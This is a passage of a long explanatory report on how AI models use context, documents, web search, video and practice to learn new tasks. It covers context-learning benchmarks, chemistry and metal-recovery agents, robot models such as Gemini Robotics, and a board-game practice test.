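Strict scoring also makes the choice of judge important. Dou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, the standard judge for CL-bench, agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time, and that people who checked 100 of its assessments found over 90% of them accurate. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise figures for a related test, CL-bench Life, whose 405 tasks use everyday material such as group chats, game records and fitness logs. On individual rubrics, GPT-5.1 agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 93.2% of the time and with Gemini 3.1 Pro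 93.0%.

Even a small rate of disagreement between judges can change which tasks count as solved. Suppose a model passes 70% of its rubrics and a second judge disagrees with the first on 7% of all rubrics, half in each direction. The second judge would reject one in twenty of the rubrics that the first passed. An answer that passed all 13 rubrics, about the average in CL-bench Life, would pass them all again about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 51%).

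The overall score might change much less, because the second judge would also pass some near misses that the first had failed. Judges probably disagree mostly about a few debatable rubrics, so many solved tasks would be unaffected. Even so, a difference of a point or two between models on these tests is weak evidence that one is better.

### Requirements the request leaves out

Zhong and colleagues looked more closely at what models miss. In one of their examples, a user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events. The long document supplied with the request requires the log to contain an exact warning flag whenever an event number is missing. A model that detects the gap but leaves out the flag fails the task, even though it found the right information.

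The researchers sorted all of CL-bench's rubrics into those about the content of an answer and those about local rules like this one, which cover formats, checks, exceptions and order. Local rules made up 55.4% of the rubrics and content 22.6%, and the rest were unclear. About three quarters of the local rules could not be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% could be traced to the document.

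Local rules accounted for 75.3% of the missed requirements in the near misses, largely because there were so many rubrics about them. They were not harder than content overall. GPT-5.1 passed 76.7% of the rubrics about local rules and 73.4% of those about content.

Qi and colleagues compared requirements that a request mentions with those it leaves out. They used a rough measure, counting a rubric as unstated if less than 60% of its main words appeared in the request. Four models passed 81.1% of the stated rubrics in CL-bench Life and 67.4% of the unstated ones. In one task, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two messages later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation.

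These results suggest having the model list the requirements before it answers. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write such a list from the document, answer with the list in its context, check the answer against the list and fix any faults. Its score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%. The prompt included sample lists from other tasks, but without them the model still scored 26.7%. The best of twelve other methods gained less than one percentage point. Most of these methods searched the document for relevant passages or had the model criticise its own work.

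The list has to be written for the task at hand, before the model drafts an answer. With a list written for a different task, and no checking or repair, GPT-5.1 scored 19.8%, less than with no list. When it wrote the list only after drafting an answer, it scored 23.7%. By then it had chosen the answer's structure, which repairs could not easily change.

Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Don't Memorize*, turned each document into a structured set of rules and had the model write small programs to check some of them. In *Ask Before You Answer*, the model instead wrote questions about what the user wanted and what it needed to find. These are some of the newest scores:

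| Test | Model | Method | Direct answer | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | GPT-5.1 | List of requirements | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| CL-bench | Gemini 3 Pro | List of requirements | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| CL-bench | Kimi K2.5 | Structured rules | 15.4% | 21.4% |
| CL-bench | GLM-5 | Structured rules | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| CL-bench Life | Grok 4.7 | Questions | 17.5% | 28.4% |
| CL-bench Life | Kimi K3 | Questions | 19.0% | 24.7% |
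| CL-bench Life | GPT-6-Luna | Questions | 12.1% | 16.5% |

Material with images looks no easier. On *CLBench-V* (2026), which includes charts, maps and web pages, the best of six models scored 0.2847 overall. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may understate what the best models can do.

General advice can account for much of the gain. GPT-6-Luna's score on CL-bench Life rose from 12.1% to 17.0% when it was prompted to read every relevant part, include every qualifying item and follow the user's formatting rules. Adding the questions raised the score to 18.8%, but a final round of checking and repair lowered it to 16.5%. The general advice added no new information about the task, so the model must already have been able to meet some of the requirements.

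A model can identify a requirement and still fail to meet it. When GPT-5.1 used Zhong and colleagues' full method, its own list of requirements covered 83% of the rubrics it still failed and omitted 14.9%. Some of this coverage may have been partial, since the lists only partly covered about a third of all the rubrics the researchers compared.

### Rules that nobody has written down

A furnace log might list the temperature, materials and result of 200 melts but not which settings work. The CL-bench tasks most like this are those on data and simulations, where the model often has to find a pattern before applying it. The ten models averaged 11.8% on these tasks, about six points lower than on the other categories.

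Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at inferring rules than at applying them, though results varied across the rule-inference tasks. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those based on experimental data, above its overall score of 23.7%, but only 16.8% of those based on observations, such as records of events that nobody controlled. Most models solved less than 11% of those set in simulated environments. The documents for rule-inference tasks were also longer, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 10,400 for the whole test, and length alone lowers scores. These tasks had fewer rubrics than average, so stricter grading does not explain the results.

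Attempts to help models also suggest that finding a pattern is a separate difficulty. Turning documents into structured rules raised Kimi K2.5's score on procedures from 17.2% to 26.1%, but all four models that Qi and colleagues tested this way did slightly or clearly worse on data and simulations. A program can extract a rule that a manual states, but a table of measurements doesn't state the rule behind it. Zhong and colleagues' lists, however, raised GPT-5.1's score on data and simulations from 18.2% to 21.2%, or about six more tasks out of 199.

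## Laboratory chemistry and metal extraction: turning published procedures into experiments

A textbook explains the smelting method, which a reader would have to work out from a furnace log. A paperclip machine that had learned the textbook account in pretraining could at least describe how to get iron from ore. Whether it could smelt iron itself depends partly on how much that account leaves out.

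In a blast furnace, workers load iron ore, limestone and coke (a fuel made from coal that is mostly carbon) at the top, and blow in air heated to 1,000 °C or more near the bottom. The coke burns, and the resulting gas reacts with more coke to form carbon monoxide, which removes the oxygen from the ore:

C + O₂ → CO₂

CO₂ + C → 2CO

Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

The limestone breaks down into lime, which combines with silica in the ore to form slag, a molten waste that floats on the iron:

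CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

CaO + SiO₂ → CaSiO₃

Workers then drain off the iron at about 1,500 °C.

These equations also give the quantities. A tonne of iron takes 1.43 tonnes of pure iron oxide and 0.32 tonnes of carbon. Real furnaces use more carbon, partly because some of the carbon monoxide escapes unused. Each kilogram of silica takes 1.67 kilograms of limestone, so a tonne of ore with 5% silica needs about 83 kilograms of limestone. A model can easily do this calculation, but only after someone has measured the silica in the ore, and the equations don't include that step.

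| Part of the job | What a textbook usually contains | What the operator still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Ore, coke and limestone go in at the top | How much limestone this ore needs, and how damp the materials are |
| Blowing | Hot air goes in near the bottom | How much air this load lets through |
| Draining | Iron comes out at about 1,500 °C | Whether the furnace is cooling, and how to correct it in time |
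| Faults | A few well-known ones | What went wrong before in this furnace |

Experienced operators know much of what is in the last column, but steelworks have little reason to publish it.

### What published recipes leave out

Research on other materials gives some idea of how large such gaps are. Between 2016 and 2019, Wenhao Sun worked on a project that used software to extract recipes for inorganic materials from scientific papers. It collected 31,782 recipes for making materials by heating solids and 35,675 for making them in solution. *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024) reviews what went wrong.

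In a check of 100 paragraphs about heating solids, 30 did not name all the starting materials and products, so even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction from the paragraph alone. Some of the missing details may have been elsewhere in the papers.

Other details never reach a paper. Chemists told Sun that some compounds are easier to make in winter than in summer, that a metal container can produce a different crystal form of calcium carbonate than a plastic one, and that the way someone grinds a powder can affect how well a battery material works. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a model could learn every published recipe for a material and still lack details needed to make it.

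### Coscientist

An agent can fill some of these gaps by looking things up. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Coscientist, which was built around OpenAI's GPT-4. It had four commands, for searching the web, reading equipment manuals, running calculations and carrying out experiments.

The researchers asked it to perform two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which use a palladium catalyst to join carbon-based molecules. The request named the reactions but left out the quantities, the conditions and the commands for the laboratory robot. Coscientist worked through the job in five steps:

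1. It searched the web for the reactions and their usual conditions. About half of its searches led to Wikipedia.
2. It chose ingredients from those on a plate in front of the robot, and never picked one that belonged to the wrong reaction.
3. It calculated how much of each ingredient to use.
4. It wrote a program for the robot, which measures out liquids, and for a device that heats and shakes the mixture.
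5. The program used the wrong name for a heater command, so Coscientist consulted the manual, corrected the program and ran it again.

Chemical analysis then detected the intended product of each reaction. The fifth step is good evidence of learning during a task, because the heating device came out after GPT-4's training data cut-off.

People still chose the reactions, prepared solutions of suitable ingredients and moved the plates by hand. Boiko and colleagues note that people made no decisions during the work, but the plate held only two catalysts and two bases, which narrowed the choices from the start. An equivalent experiment in iron smelting would provide a furnace with ore, coke and limestone already beside it.

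In one smaller test, Coscientist had to find out which wells on a plate held red, yellow and blue liquids. It took measurements and solved the problem, but only after a prompt to think about how colours absorb light. In another, it used a manual to write code for a remote laboratory in a programming language that was new to GPT-4. The code ran, but the equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample. Boiko and colleagues concluded that such laboratories need automatic quality checks.

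They also measured how much web search helped when a model only had to write a procedure. Graders scored procedures for seven common compounds from 1 to 5 and counted anything below 3 as a failure. Without search, every model got ibuprofen wrong. With search, GPT-4 reached 3 for ibuprofen and scored 5 in every trial for four other compounds, including aspirin. For two very common compounds, GPT-4 with search did worse than some models without it, possibly because those models already knew the procedures. The strongest models in the desktop tests likewise gained little from tutorials for familiar software.

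Coscientist could also use its own results to improve a reaction. In a game based on published measurements, it had 20 tries to find high-yielding conditions for a Suzuki reaction, and its choices improved as it went. *Crucible* (2026), a more recent test of chemistry agents, includes a case from the same measurements, with 384 possible combinations and 20 tries. *Crucible* reports that MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, got full marks on this case. One of the model's first five choices gave a yield of 72%, compared with 67.4% expected from random search and a best possible yield of 84.6%.

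The measurements were public, so a model might have learned some of them in training. Boiko and colleagues could not rule this out for GPT-4, but they argued that a model with that knowledge would have made better first guesses. In both tests, each try involved looking up a number in a table instead of running a reaction.

### Recovering metals

Laboratory agents built since then vary in how much they do themselves. The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes some that leave only the final experiment to people. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) presents an agent connected to robots that make and examine air-sensitive materials in a sealed, air-free chamber.

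The project closest to the iron question is CICERO, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks*. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan how to recover valuable metals from three liquids. One was wastewater from oil and gas wells, and the other two were acids in which they had dissolved different kinds of magnet.

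The method was precipitation, in which a chemical makes one metal form a solid while the others stay dissolved. The agent received research papers, technical reports and a measurement of the elements in each liquid. It chose which metal was worth recovering and which chemicals to add, planned 96 small experiments at a time, and wrote code for a robot to run them.

| Source of the liquid | Metal recovered | Chemicals chosen | Result |
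|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas wells | Magnesium | Sodium hydroxide | 99.4% pure, with 86% recovered |
| Samarium-cobalt magnets | Samarium | Sodium bicarbonate and sodium hydroxide | At least 89% pure in the best 15% of samples, after two rounds |
| Neodymium-iron-boron magnets | Neodymium and praseodymium together | Sodium oxalate | Over 99% pure, with 93% recovered |

In the last liquid, iron was the main impurity, at more than twice the concentration of neodymium. The agent had proposed testing sodium hydroxide as well as sodium oxalate. At low concentrations, sodium hydroxide recovered only 26% of the valuable metals, and at higher concentrations it also precipitated a lot of iron.

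Separating neodymium from praseodymium was much harder because they are neighbours in the periodic table. One further round multiplied the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium by up to 1.35, which would take it from about 4:1 to 5.4:1. Ritchhart and colleagues consider this competitive for a single round, but the conditions that separated the two metals best also recovered much less of them.

The researchers' prompt specified the general method, a simple process "like precipitation" using common chemicals, but left the agent to choose the metal, chemicals and concentrations. People also demagnetised the magnets, ground them up and dissolved them in acid before the agent's part began, and later carried the plates between machines. They corrected the maximum concentration of sodium oxalate and told the agent to avoid volumes too small to measure precisely. They also had to add the location of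 a rubbish bin, which a chemist would hardly think to write down, to the robot's program so that it could dispose of things.

CICERO is good evidence that an agent can plan real metal recovery with little help. It is weaker evidence about where the knowledge came from, because Gemini may have learned most of this chemistry in pretraining, and Ritchhart and colleagues do not report a comparison with an agent that lacked the documents. The experiments were also tiny, and even a larger test of the magnesium method used only 20 millilitres of water and produced about 0.11 grams of solid.

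Smelting has been studied much less. *MineralExp* (2026) tests how well agents design experiments for mineral exploration, which comes before metal extraction. There seems to be no good published experiment in which an agent took smelting methods from the literature and used them to get metal from ore.

### Recipes from a model and from a chemist

Making ceramics is closer to smelting, because both involve heating minerals in a furnace. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026) had a chemist and a language model write recipes for the same metal oxides. People then followed each recipe twice.

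In the first round, the chemist's recipes produced known materials in 83% of trials and the model's in 75%. When the target was an unreported material, the chemist's recipes led to signs of something new in 17% of trials and the model's in 22%. Each figure has a margin of error of eight to ten points, so chance could easily account for the differences.

Seeing the results of the first round helped both make one nickel oxide. Their first recipes used too little heat or oxygen pressure, but their second ones worked. Bassen and colleagues also found a new barium-platinum oxide, mostly by luck, when an ingredient in one of the chemist's recipes reacted with the platinum container.

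This result is favourable to the model, but the standard was easy to meet. A recipe for a known material counted as a success if X-rays detected any of the target, even when most of the product was something else. A furnace that produced a few drops of iron in a pool of slag would meet that standard. A single chemist wrote all the human recipes, so the results don't show how the model compares with chemists in general.

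The model's recipes were more detailed than the chemist's, but they often listed options, such as a final temperature anywhere from 1,200 to 1,400 °C, and left the person at the furnace to choose. For one target, a barium-cerium oxide, a recipe from the model offered two routes, and only one worked.

A recipe from the chemist for the same target also worked once and failed once, though both trials followed identical steps. Bassen and colleagues suggest that differences in furnace, humidity or ingredient quality may explain the different results. A better-written recipe would have prevented this only if its writer had known which of these factors mattered.

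In another case, someone cleaned a platinum container with acid, a routine step that was not in the recipe, and accidentally left the acid in until it evaporated. Crystals of another new compound had formed inside.

### Adapting a published procedure

A published procedure rarely fits a laboratory's own materials and equipment exactly, so scientists have to change it. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could make such changes. They compared published laboratory procedures with versions that working scientists had altered, and turned the differences into 149 questions. A good answer had to address the change and its effects on later steps.

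Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available points, and the other eight models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Unlike scores on CL-bench, these include partial credit, so 59.2% is not the share of problems Opus 5 solved. All nine models had the published procedure in their context and could search the internet, so they did not lose points for lack of access to ordinary sources.

Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental results, but worse when a question depended on unwritten knowledge, such as which explanation an expert would consider most likely. The smelting textbook lacks roughly the same kind of judgement.

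Taking the best of ten answers to each question raised Opus 5's score to 75.3%. In a real laboratory, someone would have to recognise the best answer, which might require the expertise the model lacked.

The scores also depend somewhat on the grader. When Opus 5 replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the grader on 20 questions, every model's score rose. Opus 5's own score rose the most, from 55.0% to 65.6%, though it came first with either grader.

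Only one of the 149 questions is about chemical synthesis, and the rest cover laboratory biology. Sivakumar and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so scores on everyday changes would probably be higher. They did not test people on the questions, and nobody carried out the models' answers. The test did not include any GPT-6 models, and the best current models may well do better.

### The missing record of failures

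Experimental chemists told Sun that a recipe good enough to publish often takes 10 to 30 attempts. If papers contain only the final attempt, at least nine in ten attempts go unpublished. A model trained on these papers can learn what worked, but it has little chance to learn what fails or which small change turned a failure into a success.

Published recipes reflect chemists' habits as well as good chemistry. Sun and David examined 237 recipes for a well-known family of superconductors and related materials. About 80% used barium carbonate as the source of barium, which requires long heating and usually repeated grinding. Barium peroxide can produce the superconductor in 25 minutes, although it is harder to weigh accurately because it slowly reacts with air. A model that learned which barium source is most common in these recipes would recommend barium carbonate, the slower option.

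Temperatures and times have the same problem. Chemists often choose a starting temperature using a rule of thumb about melting points, and leave a furnace on overnight because it is convenient. One earlier model could predict the published temperature to within 100 °C in half of all cases, but the published temperature may not have been the best one.

Choosing conditions at random may avoid some of this bias. In *Rolling the dice again*, researchers recall that their own random experiments produced stronger and more useful models. Sun and David, who discuss the same work, add that these models did better than ones trained on a larger set of experiments that people had chosen.

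Published recipes can still lead to new ideas. Sun noticed that some chemists had combined two ingredients first and added the third later. This suggested that powders react two at a time, and that a bad first pairing can use up most of the energy that drives the reaction. A robotic laboratory later tested the idea on 35 materials, and choosing ingredients to avoid bad first pairings often worked better than the standard approach. Sun and David thought people, not machines, would have to produce such explanations for the foreseeable future, but they were writing in 2024 about much weaker models than those available now.

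### The dispute over the A-Lab

Learning from experiments also requires knowing what they produced. In November 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Its first recipes came from models trained on published papers. When a recipe failed, the A-Lab planned another, partly by assuming that powders react in pairs.

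The A-Lab identified its products from their X-ray scattering patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, disputed many of these identifications. The A-Lab's targets were ordered compounds, in which each element has its own positions in the crystal. In a disordered compound, different elements share the same positions more or less at random. Ordered and disordered compounds can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

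The A-Lab team later checked the X-ray patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that the system had been right about 36 of 40 compounds and that the other four were inconclusive. They removed one more because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended total as 36 compounds from 57 targets.

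The correction supports the claim that the robots could make most of their targets, but not the original impression that the A-Lab had discovered dozens of materials. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the group, had already accepted in 2023 that a person could analyse the samples better, Chemistry World reported. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

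An agent making iron would have an easier time because standard tests can measure the carbon and impurities in the metal, but it would still need to recognise that testing was part of the task.

A similar problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials. Its developers chose one compound to show that the system worked, and researchers made a disordered version of it in a laboratory. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt found that the disordered version was a known compound that was already in MatterGen's training data.

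## Robots: looking up a rule and carrying it out by hand

In most of the laboratory experiments, people still carried the plates and loaded the furnaces. A robot doing this work would need to know the procedure and be able to handle the objects. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, can look up a rule on the web during a task, but it learned how to grasp things beforehand, from recordings of robots.

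*Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and rubbish bins based on the user's location. The robot has to search for the local recycling rules, identify the objects, work out which bin each belongs in and put it there. The user mentions the location but not the rules, so finding them is an unspecified sub-task.

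### The tasks that needed a web search

The technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), covers eight long tasks, four on each of two kinds of two-armed robot. Three of them called for a web search:

| Task | Request | What the robot had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sort Trash | Sort the objects into the correct bins | The local recycling rules |
| Nut Allergy | Put all the food that a vegetarian with a nut allergy can't eat into the basket | That this means the sardines and the granola |
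| Mushroom Risotto | Pack all the ingredients for a mushroom risotto | That it needs the mushrooms, rice and stock cubes |

Robots earn points for each part of a job. In the risotto task, each ingredient in the basket earns a quarter of the points, and the last quarter is for not doing anything unrelated. A robot that packed only the rice would therefore score 50%.

Across the eight tasks, the full system often scored close to 80%. The model that controls the arms scored at most 44% when it did its own planning. In a second baseline, the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash did the planning for the same arm-control model. On the more complex tasks, the full system made nearly twice as much progress as this baseline.

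These figures don't show how much the web contributed, because they include five tasks that needed no search and the team did not test the full system with search switched off. Search probably helped most with the rubbish, because recycling rules differ from place to place. The planner had very likely already learned in pretraining that risotto contains rice and that granola often contains nuts.

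The team also sorted the failed steps by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Failed movement | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for most of the improvement. In the full system, bad plans and failed movements were equally common. If 22% of steps fail and the robot never retries, it will finish a three-step job about 47% of the time (0.78³) and a nine-step job about 11% of the time. The planner checks whether each step has worked, so retries should raise these rates.

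### One model to plan and another to move

The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, takes in text and images and produces text. It can call tools, including Google Search and Gemini Robotics 1.5, a *vision-language-action model* that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Developers usually build such a model from one already trained on web text and images. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, gets general knowledge from the internet this way, according to *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026).

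The Gemini Robotics Team explains how the two models would pack a suitcase for a trip to London:

1. The planner checks the user's itinerary and the weather forecast, and decides which clothes to take.
2. It sends the action model an instruction in words, such as to pack the rain jacket.
3. The action model splits this into parts that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket.
4. It may split these further, into movements such as closing the gripper.
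5. It outputs the numbers that control the robot.

Online information enters only at the first step, where the planner turns what it finds into a short instruction for the arms. The action model has to rely on its training for the parts of the movement that the instruction leaves out.

*CLIFT* (2026) describes a humanoid robot running a version of Gemini Robotics. The model sets target angles for the arm and hand joints, and a target walking speed and direction. Each output covers the next 1.6 seconds. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, keeps the robot balanced and works out the commands for all its joints.

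Gemini Robotics 1.5 learned to produce such numbers by training on recordings of three kinds of robot doing thousands of tasks, and on public text, images and video. The robot that did the allergy and risotto tasks needed extra training to make it more reliable at long jobs. So even a task whose rule came from the web relied on a lot of preparation with real robots.

### What a written instruction leaves out

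People who write recipes and recycling guides assume that the reader can already pick things up. They leave out almost everything that an arm has to do, including how hard to grip. Suppose a robot holds a can between two fingers. To stop it from slipping, each finger has to press with a force of at least:

N = mg / 2μ

Here m is the can's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between the can and the fingers. A 400-gram can with μ = 0.4 needs 4.9 newtons from each finger. If the can is wet and the friction halves, it needs 9.8 newtons. The label gives the weight of the contents, but no web page gives the friction between this can and these fingers. The robot can't always grip hard to be safe, because it would crush the mushrooms.

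Timing is also missing. The fingers have to close after they reach the can and before the arm lifts, and a sentence can describe that sequence without specifying how long each movement should take.

The right movement also depends on the robot's body. The same instruction calls for different joint angles in a long arm and a short one, and a five-fingered hand can hold things that a two-fingered gripper can't. The Gemini Robotics Team tested each robot on tasks that only a different robot had done in the training recordings. Models trained on data from a single robot did poorly. Adding data from the other robots helped, as did a training method meant to align their movements. This method helped the humanoid least, perhaps because its body differed most from the others. If even a precise recording of one robot transfers only partly to another, a paragraph of text is unlikely to be enough to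 teach a robot how to move.

### Adding video of people

Video shows the movement that text leaves out, but *IGRD* (2026) notes that it lacks the record of actions that comes with robot data. People in household videos, unlike the Minecraft players, press no keys that could be inferred, so researchers usually estimate the hand's position in each frame and treat its path as if a robot had followed it.

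Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested this approach on π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists recorded 14 hours of four household tasks. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions, and the researchers added written descriptions of each step. They then fine-tuned the model on robot data alone, or on an equal mix of robot data and human video. In each task, something important appeared only in the human video:

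| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, and the others measure how many objects or eggs ended up in the right place. These are large gains from so little video, but much of what the robot learned was where things go. It could already pick up eggs and place them in cartons, but without the human video it distributed them at random, which explains a score not far above 50%.

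The video also improved movement. For the eggs and the table, the model produced movements without a separate planning step, so the gain must have come through the part that predicts actions. However, Kareer and colleagues used only robot data to teach the model when to open and close the gripper, because it is difficult to judge from video how far a hand has closed around an object.

Human video also helped only after the model had trained on varied robot data. The researchers repeated the experiment with models whose earlier robot training differed in variety. Models with none of this training, or with only a quarter of the full variety, gained nothing from the human video. Models with three quarters of the variety showed clear gains, which increased when the earlier training also included other kinds of robot. In models with more varied training, the internal representations of human and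 robot recordings overlapped more, which may be why these models could apply what they learned from human video to robots.

For the eggs and the dresser, human video was nearly as useful as the same amount of new data from the robot. For clearing the table, human data alone gave a score of 25%, compared with 65% for data from the robot. The value of video seems to vary a lot by task, and four tasks are too few to say which kinds of task benefit most.

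### A hundred times more video

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed at about 354 hours and varied the amount of human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. They trained an ordinary vision-language-action model and a *world-action model*, which also predicts what the camera will see next. They then trained both models further on robot data and tested them in simulated kitchens.

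| Model | With about 18 hours of human video | With about 1,850 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | 38.3% | 43.8% |
| World-action model | 39.6% | 45.4% |

A hundredfold increase in video raised the success rate by five to six percentage points. Each test had only 240 attempts, so the gains amount to 13 or 14 more successes, and either could be due to chance. Other measurements suggest that the video did help. On recordings of real robots that were not used in training, the error in predicting changes in the wrist's position fell by 20.2% for the first model and 18.8% for the second.

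Predictions of how the wrist would turn and where the fingertips would go did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in hand tracking obscure these smaller movements. Human and robot hands also touch objects differently, so the adjustment that keeps a cup steady in a human hand may not work in a robot's. More video of the same kind might teach a robot to reach for a tool more accurately but not help it much in using the tool.

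Preparing the video took a lot of work. The researchers started with about 18,000 hours and kept roughly a tenth. They cut it into complete actions, and a model wrote a detailed caption for each. Prediction errors were higher when they left the recordings uncut or reduced the captions to two words. They had recorded nearly half of the final video themselves, and the rest came from public research collections. An ordinary online video of someone fixing a tap has no hand tracking, and the camera may be pointing at the person's face.

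Some results are more favourable to video. Yuan and colleagues cite *HumanScale* (2026), which found that carefully selected human demonstrations can be more useful in pretraining than an equal amount of robot data. Filming people is much easier than operating robots, so this could make training far cheaper. But selected demonstrations are quite different from the videos that happen to be online.

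### The newest robots

DeepMind's next generation of robot models still separates planning from movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model that controls a humanoid's whole body, where the earlier models controlled only the upper half. When a user asks the robot to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. It can also tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. The new planner can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

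A smaller model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, though it has already been trained extensively on other robots. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, has used much more data. The full title of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) refers to more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, or recordings of movement.

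Parada acknowledges that the robots need to walk faster and that their hands don't yet match human precision and speed. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also reports that dexterity lags behind. On November 10, DeepMind released another version, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety.

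### Has a robot learned a new skill from the web alone?

There seems to be no published case of a robot learning a new physical skill only from ordinary web pages and videos. The Gemini systems come close in one respect, since they can find a new rule online and act on it, but they learned how to move from robot data. Kareer and colleagues' robots learned from videos of people, but the researchers had arranged those videos for the purpose.

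Robot recordings may not always be necessary. Kareer and colleagues cite *Phantom* (2025), whose title refers to training robots "using only human videos". They group it with methods that rely on tracking people's hands, and describe these methods as generally brittle at a small scale. Even if robots can learn from research videos without robot data, they may not be able to learn from the videos people happen to post online. The Gemini Robotics Team listed learning from low-quality public video as future work in 2025.

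A robot can still do new things with movements it has already learned. In one of the team's tests, the training data showed robots pushing objects short distances at various places on a table. The robot then had to push a drink all the way across, which meant joining several of these movements. A robot with similar training in shovelling might be able to look up how much limestone a furnace needs and add it. Opening the furnace to drain the molten iron would probably require a new movement, and practising it would be dangerous.

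## An obscure board game: learning by practice when the internet has no guide

A board game is safe to practise on, unlike a furnace. If the internet has no good advice about the game, practice is also the main way to get better at it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench around this idea. In this test, models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a game in which the player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and pursues missions.

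Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. The game also consists almost entirely of cards, so a model with weak vision can still play, and it requires both long-term strategy and careful play from turn to turn. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play the part used in the test, and may need dozens of playthroughs to master it.

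### What the models get and what they have to find out

Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story. A player can achieve 21 objectives in that time, which include completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering certain events. The prompt contains a short version of the rules and describes the tools and the scoring. The agent can also look up the full rulebook, the cards and a map, but it does not get a list of the objectives, so it has to discover them and find a good way to reach them.

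By default, an agent plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. The prompt explains this, so the agent knows it can experiment early on without lowering its score.

A single playthrough produces more text than most of these models keep in their context. When the context reaches a set limit, usually 250,000 tokens, software replaces the earlier text with a much shorter summary. This *compaction* happens several times in each playthrough. A summary can easily lose details, such as what a particular card did on the third day, but the agent can save them in a folder of notes that compaction leaves unchanged. Because the weights stay fixed, the agent can carry what it learns in an early game into a later one only through the summaries or the notes.

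More room in the context did not always help. Epoch AI ran five models with the usual limit and with a limit of about 90% of the longest context each model allows, typically 880,000 to 950,000 tokens. The table converts the differences into objectives:

| Model | Effect of the lower limit on the score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.8 objectives higher |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.9 higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.7 higher |
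| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1 higher |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.5 lower |

Models also did worse with longer documents in CL-bench, so a full record of earlier games may sometimes be harder to use than a good summary.

### Thirty games without improvement

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played up to 30 times in a row, and their scores stayed roughly flat. All three were far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player achieved.

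The researchers guessed that new human players would achieve zero to eight objectives in their first game, mostly towards the lower end, and expected the models to do better than many of them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat models from a year earlier because they started at a higher level, but they learned no more from playing than the older models did.

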